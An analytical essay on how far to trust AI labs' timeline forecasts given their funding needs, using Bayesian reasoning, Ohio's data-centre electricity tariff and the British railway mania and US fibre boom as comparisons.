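OpenAI had no share sale to promote when it made its intern announcement. Altman told CNBC on September 29 that he had no timeline for going public (Constantin, 2026, *'We now have an AI research intern'*). Since April, OpenAI has also had no AGI clause that would reduce its payments to Microsoft. But it was still losing billions of dollars a quarter and would need investors again whether or not it went public.

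### A study that could separate the explanations

To measure the effect of money, researchers would need to know what leaders believed before they spoke. Each month, the leaders and senior researchers of several labs could give an independent organisation their odds for a fixed list of milestones. The organisation would keep the answers sealed for a few years. It would also collect what the same people told the public, investors and new recruits, and record their shareholdings.

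Unexpected changes in funding that had nothing to do with AI would help show whether forecasts follow the need for money or the evidence. For example, an investor might withdraw because its property business had failed, or a regulator might block a deal on competition grounds. An investor who withdrew after trying a disappointing model wouldn't help, because the model's poor performance would also be evidence about AI.

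Suppose the heads of Lab A and Lab B both predict AGI in 2032 in sealed forecasts but say 2031 in public. Lab A then loses $20 billion of promised funding for an unrelated reason, and its leader starts saying 2030. Lab B keeps its funding, and its leader still says 2031. If both sealed forecasts stay at 2032, the shortage of money has moved Lab A's public date by a year without changing its leader's mind. If Lab A's sealed forecast also moves to 2031, the need for money has probably changed what its leader believes. If both labs' sealed and public forecasts move together, new evidence about AI is the more likely cause.

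One such case would prove little, because forecasts also change for no clear reason. Suppose ordinary changes in a leader's publicly forecast date have a standard deviation of one year, and funding shocks shift the date by half a year on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 63 independent funding shocks and 63 comparison cases, but there are perhaps half a dozen leading labs. Surveying thousands of employees wouldn't help, since everyone at a lab experiences the same shock. Smaller AI start-ups would supply more cases, but their forecasts matter less.

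Labs would also have to agree to take part, and their lawyers might object, because investors suing over a public forecast of 2028 could use a sealed forecast of 2035 as evidence. Court cases may release some private messages anyway, but lawyers would choose the ones that helped their case, so they wouldn't be a fair sample of what leaders believed.

Anthropic's share sale offers a cruder test. The company now has much more cash, so its leaders should feel less pressure to predict early success, but they also face more legal risk when they make public forecasts. An anonymous survey would avoid most of that risk. Anthropic could repeat its August 2026 questions once employees have had time to sell their shares, and compare each person's answers before and after. Those who sold might become less optimistic because they had less at stake, or they might have sold because they had already become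 less optimistic. Another survey just before employees were first allowed to sell would help distinguish between these explanations.

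## How much should an outsider discount a company's forecast?

Until someone runs such a study, outsiders have to judge a company's forecast without knowing what its leaders privately believe. They can judge it better by asking how likely the company would be to say "soon" even if success were a long way off.

### What the word "soon" is worth

Suppose you put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 30%, and then a lab announces that AGI will arrive by that date. If the forecast is true, there is perhaps a 95% chance that the lab would make it. But suppose the lab needs investors so badly that there is an 80% chance it would make the same forecast even if the forecast were false.

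Imagine 1,000 worlds like ours. AGI arrives by 2030 in 300 of them, and the lab says "soon" in 285 of those. It also says "soon" in 560 of the other 700 worlds. You have heard "soon", so you are in one of 845 worlds, and AGI arrives by 2030 in 285 of them, or 34%. The announcement has raised your estimate by only four percentage points, from 30%.

Bayes' rule gives the answer for any such case. If q is the chance that the lab would say "soon" when it is false, then:

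P(AGI by 2030, given "soon") = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × q)

| q | Your estimate after the lab says "soon" | Your estimate if the lab won't say it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 3% |
| 50% | 45% | 4% |
| 80% | 34% | 10% |
| 95% | 30% | 30% |

A lab can have a high q without lying. A sincere optimist who always expects success within five years will say "soon" as reliably as a chief executive who is trying to raise money, so their forecasts deserve the same discount. An outsider can therefore discount a forecast without first working out why the company made it.

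Even a cynic who thinks the lab would be just as likely to say "soon" if AGI were not near should stay at 30%. The forecast would count against early AGI only if the lab were more likely to make it when it was false. That could happen if labs close to success went quiet to avoid alarming regulators, while struggling labs talked up their chances. If a lab would say "soon" 60% of the time when AGI is near and 80% of the time when it isn't, hearing the forecast should lower your estimate from 30% to 24%. But OpenAI and Anthropic have usually publicised their strongest results, so labs close to success seem unlikely to go quiet.

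When q is 80%, a lab's refusal to say "soon" lowers your estimate from 30% to 10%, a much larger change than the usual optimism causes. But a refusal is only informative if the lab was free to speak. The missing date in Anthropic's S-1 is weak evidence, because lawyers would probably have wanted to leave it out whatever the company believed.

Nobody has measured q for any lab. If you think 20% and 80% are equally likely, the value to use is their average, 50%, which gives 45%. This is below the midpoint of 34% and 67% because a lab that says "soon" is more likely to be one that always says it.

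Hearing the same forecast from several labs may not help much. If three labs each had a q of 80% and decided independently, their agreement would raise your estimate to 42%. But labs share social networks and incentives, and Sarma and colleagues warn that this can lead them to make the same errors. If all three would make the forecast in exactly the same circumstances, your estimate should stay at 34%.

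### When spending is better evidence

Outsiders often look at companies' spending instead of their statements. Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, received about $500 million over a decade. By 2025, the largest technology companies were investing about 600 times that amount in AI infrastructure every year. Sarma and colleagues call this spending "skin in the game" and think it sets the current boom apart from earlier ones.

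An order is a costly signal if a company that didn't expect a boom would not place it. A data centre might cost $10 billion, earn $25 billion if demand for AI booms, and earn nothing otherwise. How confident its owner must be of a boom to build it depends on whose money is at risk and what else the owner could do with that money.

| The company's situation | Lowest chance of a boom that justifies building |
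|---|---|
| Uses its own cash, which another project would turn into $15 billion for certain | 60% |
| Uses its own cash, and could otherwise only hold on to it | 40% |
| As above, but would lose $50 billion of existing business if a boom came and it hadn't built | 13% |
| Uses $2 billion of its own cash and $8 billion of loans that it repays only in a boom | 12% |

Two companies can therefore build the same amount even if one thinks a boom is likely and the other thinks it is merely possible. Sarma and colleagues point out that the hyperscalers control much of the capital and have few other investments as attractive as AI. They also think fear of falling behind may drive some of the spending.

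Borrowed money matters more for the labs. The loan example ignores interest, and lenders who doubted the project would normally charge enough to remove much of the advantage of borrowing. But when Broadcom guarantees the debt on Anthropic's chips, lenders can rely on Broadcom's credit and worry less about whether AI will boom.

An executive who spent most of their savings on the company's shares would send a clearer signal, as would a lab that used its own cash to give up an exit clause. But even these actions would only show a belief about profits, and those profits could come from ordinary AI.

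### Counting the same belief twice

Suppose a lab with a q of 50% predicts AGI by 2030, which raises your estimate from 30% to 45%. The lab then signs a large computing contract. If you treat the contract as a separate piece of evidence of the same strength, your estimate rises to 61%. But if the lab signed because of its forecast, you have counted one belief twice and should have stayed at 45%. The right estimate is probably in between, because a lab that didn't believe its forecast might publish it but refuse to sign.

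Sarma and colleagues describe a circularity between forecasts and investment that matters in practice. Investors fund a lab because of its forecast, and the lab's supporters then cite the investment as proof that the forecast is credible.

The same money can be counted a third time. Some models use the growth of compute to estimate when AGI will arrive, so they predict earlier dates when companies buy more chips. Sarma and colleagues list compute trends, capital investment and the general shift towards earlier dates as three signals and rate the robustness of each "High", although spending on chips affects all three.

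According to a note below the table, the rating for capital investment covers how consistent and independent the signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date. Specific timeline predictions are rated "Low". Still, a high rating for independence is hard to reconcile with the warning about circularity two chapters earlier.

Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the RAND review, while human researchers directed the work, checked the sources and revised the text. These companies make some of the forecasts under review. The researchers found no sign that the models' errors favoured one side, but they had to correct drafts that overstated how confident a source was. The ratings deserve more caution than the circularity argument, because they are matters of judgement, while readers can check the argument themselves.

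### What happened when Ohio made forecasts expensive

Developers can ask a utility for electricity long before they are sure they will build a data centre. By the summer of 2025, 50 customers had asked AEP Ohio for a total of 30 gigawatts (Tomich, 2026, *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*). The combined demand of the utility's existing customers had peaked at between 8 and 10.5 gigawatts in recent years, according to the journalist Nick Evans in *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*. The utility had stopped signing up new data centres in March 2023 to study the problem, the law firm Vorys says.

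In July 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) imposed its 85% minimum payment on large new data centres. Microsoft, Amazon and Google had backed a rival settlement (PUCO, 2025). AEP Ohio (2025) said data centre owners would also have to prove that they could afford their obligations.

AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* first requires a developer to control a site and pay up to $100,000 for an engineering study. To go further, the developer must promise to repay all of the utility's construction costs if it cancels or delays by more than a year. Unless it has strong credit and plenty of cash, it must also provide a guarantee or collateral worth half its minimum payments over the contract.

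AEP Ohio reported the results to the regulator in a letter on February 12, 2026. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* describes the letter.

| Stage | Power requested | What the developer had to risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new rules | More than 30 gigawatts | Little |
| Engineering study | 13.0 gigawatts at 36 sites | A site and up to $100,000 |
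| Signed contract | 5.6 gigawatts | Years of minimum payments, and often collateral |

Requests fell by 81%, and more than half of the original total disappeared before anyone had to sign a contract. A $100,000 fee is trivial for a project that would cost billions, so many of these requests were probably not serious. But developers already knew what the contract would demand, so the fee may not be why they dropped out.

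AEP Ohio says the rules filtered out speculative projects, as intended. But the president of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which is challenging the rules in the state's supreme court, told Evans that the 30 gigawatts had always been a claim for the media and that the utility had never used it as a forecast for planning.

Both accounts are partly true. In a submission to PJM, the regional grid operator, AEP started with roughly 35 gigawatts of customer requests in Ohio, then counted only customers who controlled their land and were ready to sign. The requests were real, but the company already knew not to plan for all of them. Some serious developers may have moved to another state or lacked the credit to sign, so 81% is probably too high an estimate of the speculative share.

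The fall didn't last, and by late October the parent company, American Electric Power, had contracts with large customers for 84 gigawatts across its territory. Howland (2026), in *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*, attributes most of the latest increase to one 10.4-gigawatt data centre in Ohio. That is nearly twice the 5.6 gigawatts that developers had signed for under the new rules by February. Minimum payments can discourage developers who don't believe their own forecasts, but they won't stop a rich developer who sincerely believes a forecast that is wrong.

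The new rules also left the utility with little to lose from a wrong forecast of its own. Regulated utilities generally earn a return on what they build, so they can gain from high forecasts. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association reports in *Utility spin is cheap. The consequences are not* (2026) that the commission's staff found AEP Ohio had overstated the growth in demand and counted some data centres more than once. The association's members help pay for the grid, so it has a reason to want lower forecasts, but it adds that the utility accepted the corrected numbers. Canary Media reported that in September AEP Ohio still expected demand to nearly triple within a decade.

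The association also claims that the new rules caused AEP Ohio to inflate its forecast to PJM by at least 3.3 gigawatts, according to Utility Dive. AEP had told PJM that it scaled requests down to the minimum share that customers would have to pay for, which was then 60%. Raising that minimum to 85% on 13 gigawatts of requests would add about 3.3 gigawatts, which may explain the increase.

PJM (2025) discounts forecasts by letting only projects with firm commitments affect its capacity market, which pays power plants to be available in future. It also assumes a data centre will use 70% of its final capacity unless someone provides evidence for a different figure. Outsiders could treat AI forecasts similarly, starting with a standard discount and reducing it when a company supplies evidence.

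### Six things to check

We can't work out from the Ohio figures how large that discount should be for AGI forecasts, but six details of a forecast can help us estimate it. The table applies them to OpenAI's goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028.

| Check | Why it matters | OpenAI's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A vague target is easier to declare met | Fairly clear in outline, but OpenAI may judge its own success |
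| Date | Without one, a forecast can't fail | March 2028 |
| Probability | A goal may have only a small chance of success | None given, and Altman said OpenAI might "totally fail" |
| Audience | Different listeners can hear different parts of the story | The public, in the same livestream as the $1.4 trillion spending total |
| Stake | A speaker who needs money may have a higher q | OpenAI loses billions of dollars a quarter and needs investors |
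| Past record | Earlier misses are the best available guide to q | It met its September 2026 goal for a research intern, by its own measurements |

The lack of a stated probability matters most here. Without one, OpenAI's announcement should barely change an outsider's estimate for March 2028, though it is much better evidence of what OpenAI is trying to build.

A company may describe demand differently to different audiences. On the day AEP's Ohio subsidiary told the regulator that speculative demand had collapsed, AEP told investors that its contracted demand had doubled to 56 gigawatts since the autumn, according to T&D World's *AEP Adds 28 GW in Four Months to Load Additions Forecast* (2026). Both statements could be true, because about 36 of the 56 gigawatts were in Texas, but each on its own would have given a very different impression of the data-centre boom.

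### Remedies

Scoring forecasts regularly would make q easier to estimate. Sarma and colleagues propose tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a public record of who was right. One common penalty, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A leader who believes the chance is 40% can expect a penalty of 0.24 for saying 40% and 0.40 for saying 80%.

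Exaggeration therefore worsens a forecaster's score by 0.16 points on average. That won't deter a chief executive who hopes to raise $10 billion unless investors look at the scores. Sarma and colleagues also caution that people who accurately predict next year's test results may still be poor at predicting AGI.

Labs would have less of an information advantage over outsiders if independent evaluators could see their internal data. Sarma and colleagues want labs to record how many experiments AI agents run, how often the agents make errors and which research problems staff delegate to them. Labs could use a standard format and share the results securely with regulators or trusted evaluators. But a lab has little reason to go first, because its rivals might learn from the data and regulators might react to it.

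Evaluators also need independent funding. OpenAI funded the FrontierMath test and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. Even with good access, evaluators might not agree on a date, since Sarma and colleagues find that people in the same organisation often draw very different conclusions from the same data.

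These proposals concern forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but companies could also disclose the assumptions behind their capital spending, such as the revenue they expect per dollar of compute and how long they think the chips will earn money. The most useful figure would be the share of expected revenue that depends on abilities today's models lack. If one company ordered $50 billion of equipment to serve customers who are already waiting, and another ordered the same amount for models that can replace whole teams, only the second order would indicate how soon the company expects more capable models.

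Companies would object that rivals could copy their plans, and their lawyers might reduce the disclosure to a few vague sentences, especially before an initial public offering, when the safe harbour doesn't apply. A regulator could instead examine the detailed assumptions in confidence and publish only the errors it found. The Ohio commission's staff were able to spot the double counting because they examined how AEP Ohio had calculated its total.

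## What do the railway and telecom booms show?

Double counting like AEP Ohio's also helped to ruin British railway investors in the 1840s. Promoters of competing lines based their forecasts on the same travellers, and hardly anyone added the forecasts up. About 150 years later, American telecom companies laid far more optical fibre than they could use, partly because they believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Railways and the internet both proved very useful, so these booms are better comparisons for AI than a mania over something worthless.

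### How railway promoters forecast demand

A British railway company needed an Act of Parliament to force landowners to sell, and Parliament wanted evidence that people would use the line. Promoters hired specialists called traffic takers to provide that evidence. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes their method.

Observers stood at points along the existing roads day and night for two weeks and counted the stagecoaches. They assumed ten passengers for each four-horse coach and eight for each two-horse coach. The traffic taker then doubled the total, assuming a railway would attract more travellers, and usually multiplied it by a fare of two old pence a mile. For goods, he counted only those already carried by road and assumed no increase.

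The assumption that a railway would double passenger numbers was based largely on one line. Coaches between Liverpool and Manchester had carried about 450 passengers a day, and within two years of opening, the railway was carrying as many as 1,200. When the promoters of a line from London to Birmingham went to Parliament in 1832, they assumed that passenger numbers would only double. Parliament passed their bill, and later promoters copied the assumption.

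At first the method worked well. Odlyzko estimates that by 1845, railways planned in the 1830s were earning within about 5% to 10% of their forecast revenue. The modern rail forecasts that Flyvbjerg and his colleagues studied were far less accurate. The traffic takers were lucky that their errors offset one another. In the first half of 1843, the Edinburgh and Glasgow Railway carried 50% more passengers than forecast, but they paid 35% less per mile and their journeys were 20% shorter.

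Railways built in the 1830s boom cost about twice the estimates, so returns were much lower than promised. Six lines with a forecast profit of 10.3% on their capital made 4.5% in 1843, which was still better than investors could get elsewhere. Odlyzko's *This time is different* calls the boom both wildly speculative and profitable.

The traffic takers worked for people who were trying to raise money, so their early accuracy counts against the idea that such forecasts are always inflated. But in the 1830s they also faced determined opposition in Parliament from landowners, canal companies and coach operators, who all had reasons to attack a railway's figures. By the mid-1840s most of these opponents had given up, and the opposition came mainly from rival railways, often with plans for similar routes. A rival wanted Parliament to reject the other company's line but also to believe that demand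 was high. AI labs are in much the same position, since each can gain by criticising another's models but none gains by arguing that the whole market will be small.

### A false record of success

Investors could have checked how the forecasts of the 1830s had turned out. Instead, most people repeated that "traffic has exceeded the most sanguine expectations". This was true of passenger numbers, which railway managers mostly talked about, but not of revenue, which pays dividends.

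Dionysius Lardner, a popular science writer, helped spread the error. In December 1835, he advised investors to expect a railway to double the number of passengers on its route. Six months later he said the number would triple, and in a lecture two months after that he said it would quadruple. A week after the lecture, the directors of the Hull and Selby Railway gave nervous shareholders a report that cited the fourfold figure as a "statistical fact". They added that their own forecast assumed slightly less than a doubling, which made it look very cautious.

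Odlyzko thinks that warnings from the railways' most prominent critics probably encouraged investment. The Times and the Economist warned that railways would take too much capital from the rest of the economy, and the businessman and politician James Morrison feared that they would make exorbitant monopoly profits. None of them doubted that the new lines would be profitable, and few people avoid a share because its profits may be too high. Odlyzko infers this effect from the critics' arguments and doesn't measure it, but his inference makes the AI Now Institute's similar claim about warnings of dangerously powerful AI more plausible.

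An honest forecast could lower a company's share price. In August 1846, the chairman of the London and North Western Railway, George Carr Glyn, told shareholders that he doubted the company could maintain its dividend, though he stressed that his fellow directors might disagree. The shares fell from about £235 to £223 within two days.

### The approvals and the calls

Parliament authorised 91 miles of railway in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. At the end of 1845, Britain had only about 2,500 miles in service. Each new line came with its own forecast, but many of the lines would compete for the same coach passengers.

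Odlyzko tests the forecasts by applying the traffic takers' method to the whole country. In 1834, people travelled about 358 million miles by stagecoach. Doubling that distance and charging two pence a mile would bring in just under £6 million a year, and goods might add £3 million.

| Yearly revenue of British railways | Amount |
|---|---|
| Actual, 1845 | £6 million |
| Traffic takers' method applied once to the whole country | About £9 million |
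| Forecasts for lines authorised from 1844 to 1846, plus older lines | At least £24 million |
| Needed by about 1850 for the 10% return investors hoped for | £30 million to £60 million |
| Actual, 1851 | £14.4 million |

Actual revenue in 1851 was well above £9 million, mainly because the method ignored economic growth and greatly underestimated how much freight the railways would carry. Investors therefore couldn't have relied on the calculation to predict revenue, though they could have used it to see that the separate forecasts were inconsistent with one another.

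The way companies sold shares made it easy to start too many railways at once. An investor paid a small deposit and agreed to pay the rest in instalments, known as calls, when the company needed money for construction. *Bubbles and Leverage* (Campbell, 2010) finds that deposits during the boom averaged less than 10% of what investors would eventually owe. At the peak, the stock market listed almost 200 new railways, but investors had paid in enough to build fewer than 20.

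Suppose an investor puts down £10 on a £100 share. If a fully paid share rises to £110, the part-paid share is worth about £20, twice the deposit. If it falls to £90, the deposit is gone and the investor still owes £90. In 1845, investors who subscribed to a new railway and sold on its first day of trading roughly doubled their money on average, even after Campbell adjusts for market movements. Those who kept their shares had to pay further instalments when the railway called for them, and prices fell substantially in the weeks when those calls came.

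Most of the money in a lab's computing contracts also falls due years after signing. But railway investors could sometimes get out of paying by giving up their shares. A company could sue for an unpaid call or declare the share forfeited, and investors were more likely to default when the share was worth less than the next call. A lab would find it harder to get out of a take-or-pay contract.

### The collapse and what remained

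Railway share prices fell by 64% between July 1845 and October 1849. Construction spending kept growing for two years after prices peaked, and reached 6.7% of gross domestic product (GDP) in 1847, according to Campbell. That year, railway labourers outnumbered the British Army by about two to one, according to another paper by Odlyzko. Companies had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it.

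Several forecasting errors, none of them enormous, together cut railway returns by more than half. Promoters in 1845 typically forecast yearly revenue of £11.40 for every £100 of capital, which left a profit of about £7 after running costs of 40%. Construction actually cost about 50% more than planned, revenue was 30% to 40% lower, and running costs took half of revenue. On those figures, a line budgeted at £100 cost £150 and made about £3.70 a year, a return of 2.5%.

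Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway. They originally cost £50 and once rose to £120, but were worth £20 in 1849. A committee of shareholders found that the company's older lines were earning about 7% on their capital, while those authorised in 1846 were earning less than 0.1%.

Many people blamed the crash on that company's chairman, George Hudson, who had manipulated its accounts, but the first real evidence against him appeared in 1849, almost four years after share prices peaked. Inquiries into companies he hadn't controlled found few major problems. Honest accounts would have shown investors their losses sooner, but they wouldn't have brought more passengers to the new lines.

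Britain's railway network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to more than 6,000 in 1850 and about 24,000 in the early 1920s. Modern commentators often conclude that the boom was good for the country though bad for investors. The economist and journalist Tim Harford asked Odlyzko and the historians William Quinn and John Turner about this in *Are bubbles good, actually?* (2025), and they were less positive.

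Some of the money was wasted on competing lines where one would have been enough. But Odlyzko (2016) argues that central planners in the 1840s would probably have designed a less efficient system, because hardly anyone at the time understood how the economy would grow. A government planning data centres for 2035 would have much the same difficulty with AI.

### How foolish were the investors?

Odlyzko thinks railway investors suffered from a "collective hallucination". Anyone could have found the problem using published coach statistics and ordinary arithmetic, yet Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill bought shares. In October 1846, Lardner pointed out that 9,000 miles of railway would need £27 million a year from the public just to pay investors 5%, but construction spending still rose in 1847.

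*Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) examines who promised capital to new railways. Women and clergymen, stereotyped as naive investors, promised only 1.2% of it. Merchants promised 30.7%, and the top 4% of investors promised about half. Railway directors and other insiders did no better than other experienced investors, which makes it less likely that they set out to cheat everyone else.

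These figures probably understate the role of small investors. The subscriber list for the peak of the boom included only people who had promised £2,000 or more, and some of them soon sold their shares to others. Experienced investors can also have poor judgement. Odlyzko's examples of deluded investors are mostly wealthy, educated people, so the two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest.

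They disagree mainly about how much investors could have known. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, compared established railways with other companies every week from 1843 to 1850. Based on current dividends, railway shares looked too expensive in 80 of the 417 weeks. They did not look too expensive in any week once Campbell accounted for actual dividend growth over the following two years, but when he used six years of growth, they did in 41 weeks.

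Campbell concludes that investors were rational but short-sighted. They predicted the next two years well, and could hardly have foreseen the potato blight, the financial crisis of 1847 or how many rival lines Parliament would approve. The evidence is weaker for new railways than for established ones, because new railways had no dividends to compare. Campbell shows that new railways were cheaper than established ones relative to the capital they needed, but they may still have been too expensive given how little they later earned.

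The two accounts are easier to reconcile if we separate buying shares in 1845 from continuing to build in 1847. Odlyzko says investors could not have been certain that returns would disappoint until mid-1846, and that the case was weaker a year earlier, when share prices peaked. Buying at the peak may therefore have been an understandable mistake. The record spending of 1847, which came after Lardner had published his calculation, is much harder to excuse.

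Even sensible AI investors could make the same mistake. They can see a lab's revenue growing and predict the next year or two quite well, but the computing contracts they finance run much longer. As with the railways, good results in the first two years wouldn't show that the later payments were affordable.

### Internet traffic that doubled every 100 days

In 1996, a new US law opened telephone markets to more competition, and companies raced to build networks that could carry internet traffic. Many of them used a growth rate from UUNET, one of the largest carriers of that traffic, which became part of the telecom company WorldCom the same year. UUNET's executives said traffic was doubling every 100 days.

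The US Department of Commerce repeated the claim in its 1998 report *The Emerging Digital Economy* and named UUNET as the source. Reed Hundt, a former head of the US telecom regulator, wrote in a 2000 book that data traffic had been doubling every 90 days. In May 2000, WorldCom's Mike O'Dell was still telling audiences to expect at least millionfold growth over the next five years.

Kerry Coffman and Odlyzko, then researchers at the telephone company AT&T, had already contradicted this in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998), which found that traffic was roughly doubling every year. Reliable public totals had disappeared in 1995, when the US government handed the internet's main network to private companies, so Coffman and Odlyzko estimated traffic from the capacity of the carriers' lines and how full those lines were.

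Doubling every 100 days means growing about 12.6-fold in a year and 158-fold in two, while doubling every year means growing fourfold in two years. If demand doubled every year, a company that started with the right amount of capacity and expanded it at the faster rate would have had about 40 times what it needed after two years.

The claim had once been almost true. Coffman and Odlyzko estimate that traffic grew about tenfold a year in 1995 and 1996, when the public first went online in large numbers. Growth then slowed, but people kept citing the old figure. Amodei avoided a similar mistake, at least for 2027, by not ordering compute as if Anthropic's tenfold yearly growth would continue.

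Simple arithmetic could have shown that O'Dell's prediction was implausible. Coffman and Odlyzko later estimated that US networks were carrying 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month at the end of 2000. A million times the lower figure would have been enough to send every person on Earth about 10 megabits a second continuously. Most home users at the time had modems that ran at about 0.05 megabits a second.

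### Why nobody corrected the number

Odlyzko's railway study lists some conditions that help a false belief survive: some fact makes it look plausible, powerful people want others to believe it, few scholars study the subject, and nobody has to act on the belief directly. A railway investor in 1845, for instance, was choosing among new lines and had no immediate reason to check how traffic on the old ones had compared with forecasts from ten years earlier.

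The first three conditions also applied to internet traffic. Traffic really had surged for a time, few outsiders had data, and the claim helped carriers raise money, equipment makers sell to them and banks arrange the deals. A carrier whose own traffic was only doubling each year might have doubted the claim, or it might have concluded that it was losing customers to UUNET and needed to build faster. UUNET knew its own traffic but had little reason to correct a number that made it look like the leader of an extraordinary market.

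The UUNET case is the clearest historical support for the hypothesis that a need for money can affect forecasts, even if UUNET's executives didn't lie. They may have believed a number that had been right two years earlier, and everyone who heard it had a reason not to ask for an update.

### The fibre glut

Odlyzko puts the cost of new long-distance fibre networks in the United States at roughly $100 billion. Estimates in 2002 suggested that companies were using only about 3% of their installed fibre. That figure exaggerates the waste, because digging a trench costs much more than adding strands to a cable, so companies sensibly laid spare strands to avoid digging again. But engineers were also learning to send many more signals down each strand, so capacity grew even where nobody laid another cable, and prices collapsed.

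Many carriers had borrowed heavily and couldn't repay. Winstar and 360networks filed for bankruptcy in 2001, Global Crossing in January 2002 and WorldCom in July 2002. WorldCom listed $107 billion of assets, which made it the largest bankruptcy in US history at the time. Internet companies later bought or rented the abandoned fibre cheaply.

WorldCom also committed one of the largest accounting frauds on record. It overstated its profits by about $11 billion, partly by recording everyday network costs as long-term investments. A court sentenced its chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, to 25 years in prison. The telecom company Qwest paid $250 million to settle charges that it had fraudulently recorded more than $3 billion of revenue, and a jury convicted its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, of insider trading. Regulators investigated Global Crossing for swapping network capacity with other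 carriers in ways that made its sales look larger, but the case ended in a civil settlement.

These cases concerned company accounts and share sales, and nobody went to prison for claiming that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. The frauds mostly hid the lack of customers, which kept money coming in for longer. Investors who checked only for fraud would have missed the larger danger of overbuilding, which also bankrupted carriers with honest accounts.

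### How similar is AI?

The AI column below draws on figures given earlier and assumes that US GDP in 2026 is about $32 trillion.

| | Railways, 1840s | US long-distance fibre, 1996–2002 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life of the assets | Many decades for tunnels, bridges and earthworks | Decades for cables, less for the electronics | Perhaps three to six years for chips, 20 or more for buildings |
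| Use at the height of the boom | Rising traffic on older lines | About 3% of fibre by 2002 | Shortages, with rising rents for older chips |
| Source of money | Mostly individual investors, in instalments | Share sales and heavy borrowing | Profits of large technology companies, with growing debt |
| Buyers | The public and many businesses | Internet companies, businesses and other carriers | Two labs hold 89% of the compute contracts that AIStockWire counted |
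| Size | 6.7% of GDP in 1847 | About $100 billion in total, or 1% of one year's GDP | $745 billion of planned spending, or 2.3% of US GDP |
| What investors had to predict | Demand | Demand | Capability and demand |

AI spending is much higher than spending during the fibre boom but still well below the railway peak. Matching that peak, at 6.7% of US GDP, would take about $2.1 trillion a year. The $1.3 trillion that S&P expects six companies to spend in 2027 would be about 4% of GDP. Some of that money will go to other countries or to ordinary cloud computing, so the 4% figure overstates US investment in AI.

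The shortage of compute is the best reason to think that AI differs from the fibre boom. Companies are competing to rent chips that already exist, whereas most of the fibre never had a customer. But railways were busy in 1845 too, and their dividends kept rising until 1847, two years after share prices peaked. High demand today shows that companies didn't build too much in the past, but it is much weaker evidence that the data centres they have ordered for 2028 will be needed.

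Victorian investors lost money on tunnels that trains still use, so a failed boom can leave something useful behind. This is less true of AI, because its chips would wear out or become obsolete within a few years. But companies could also work off a surplus of chips fairly quickly by not replacing them, whereas railway dividends were barely back to their old level 20 years later.

Large technology companies can also bear losses that would have ruined a fibre start-up or a middle-class family in 1849. That protection is shrinking as they borrow more and guarantee other companies' debts. The small number of buyers is another risk. Losing a few thousand passengers made little difference to a railway, but Oracle would be hurt immediately if OpenAI stopped paying.

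AI investors also have to guess what future models will be able to do, an uncertainty with no close parallel in the earlier booms. By 1845, everyone knew that trains worked, and a passenger in 1850 bought much the same service. If AI progress disappoints, demand may too. But a better model can make the chips a company already owns more valuable, whereas better timetables would not have greatly increased the value of a railway through an empty valley.

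Adding up the forecasts, as Odlyzko did for railways, gives a less alarming total for AI. OpenAI has forecast revenue of $350 billion in 2030, and Anthropic's share price at its public offering implied revenue of roughly $535 billion to $700 billion. Together these come to at most $1.05 trillion, which is less than 1% of the world economy today, while railway investors were implicitly expecting revenue of more than 10% of Britain's GDP. The two labs' figures aren't impossible, but both companies may be counting the same customers, and Google and others are competing for those customers too.

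### A study of whether AI is a bubble

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, propose a test for whether AI is a financial bubble. They treat an asset's price as the value of the money it will eventually earn plus a bubble component, which survives because investors expect to sell at a higher price. Nobody can observe the first part directly. If an analyst thinks a company is worth $200 billion and the market values it at $300 billion, the extra $100 billion may be a bubble, or the analyst may have underestimated the company.

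They therefore want researchers to combine several kinds of evidence:

- A valuation of each company under several scenarios, such as slow adoption or a price war.
- Statistical tests for explosive prices, which rise faster the higher they already are.
- A model that looks for growth faster than exponential, with oscillations that become more and more rapid.
- Measures of hype, such as news coverage, internet searches and the number of new share sales.
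- A check on whether revenue from AI can cover the equipment's wear, its running costs and a return on the money invested.

Wang and Chen don't run any of these tests, despite their study's subtitle, *A Multi-Method Evaluation*. They judge from other people's evidence that AI is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They see the greatest risk in highly valued private labs, AI applications with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. They think the leading chip makers' valuations are much better supported, because those companies already earn large profits.

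Separating the industry into layers is useful because a data-centre developer can fail while a chip maker prospers. But the tests wouldn't settle the matter even if someone ran them. As Wang and Chen acknowledge, a statistical test can flag a price as explosive when the company's revenue is also growing explosively. The term "localized" is also so vague that it fits almost any outcome except a general crash or no crash.

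Nvidia's profits are weaker evidence than they look, because much of the $75.2 billion of data-centre revenue it reported in a single quarter was other companies' capital spending. Railway contractors were also busy in 1847, when construction peaked, but the lines they were building went on to earn less than their owners expected. One of Wang and Chen's untested hypotheses is that bubble risk rises when companies justify AI spending by demand that depends on more AI spending.

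### Right about the technology, wrong about the date

James Morrison, the critic who feared excessive railway profits, made one of the best long-range forecasts of the period. In 1846, he suggested that railways might earn £28 million a year in profit within 20 or 30 years, and they did so 29 years later, in 1875. But many investors were counting on profits of that size by about 1850, so a correct forecast about the technology was of little use to them.

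An AI lab could fail in the same way if, as in Amodei's example, its "country of geniuses" arrives a year late. Whoever buys its assets after the bankruptcy may then get most of the benefit. Evidence that AI is useful therefore can't by itself justify a contract with payments due in 2028.

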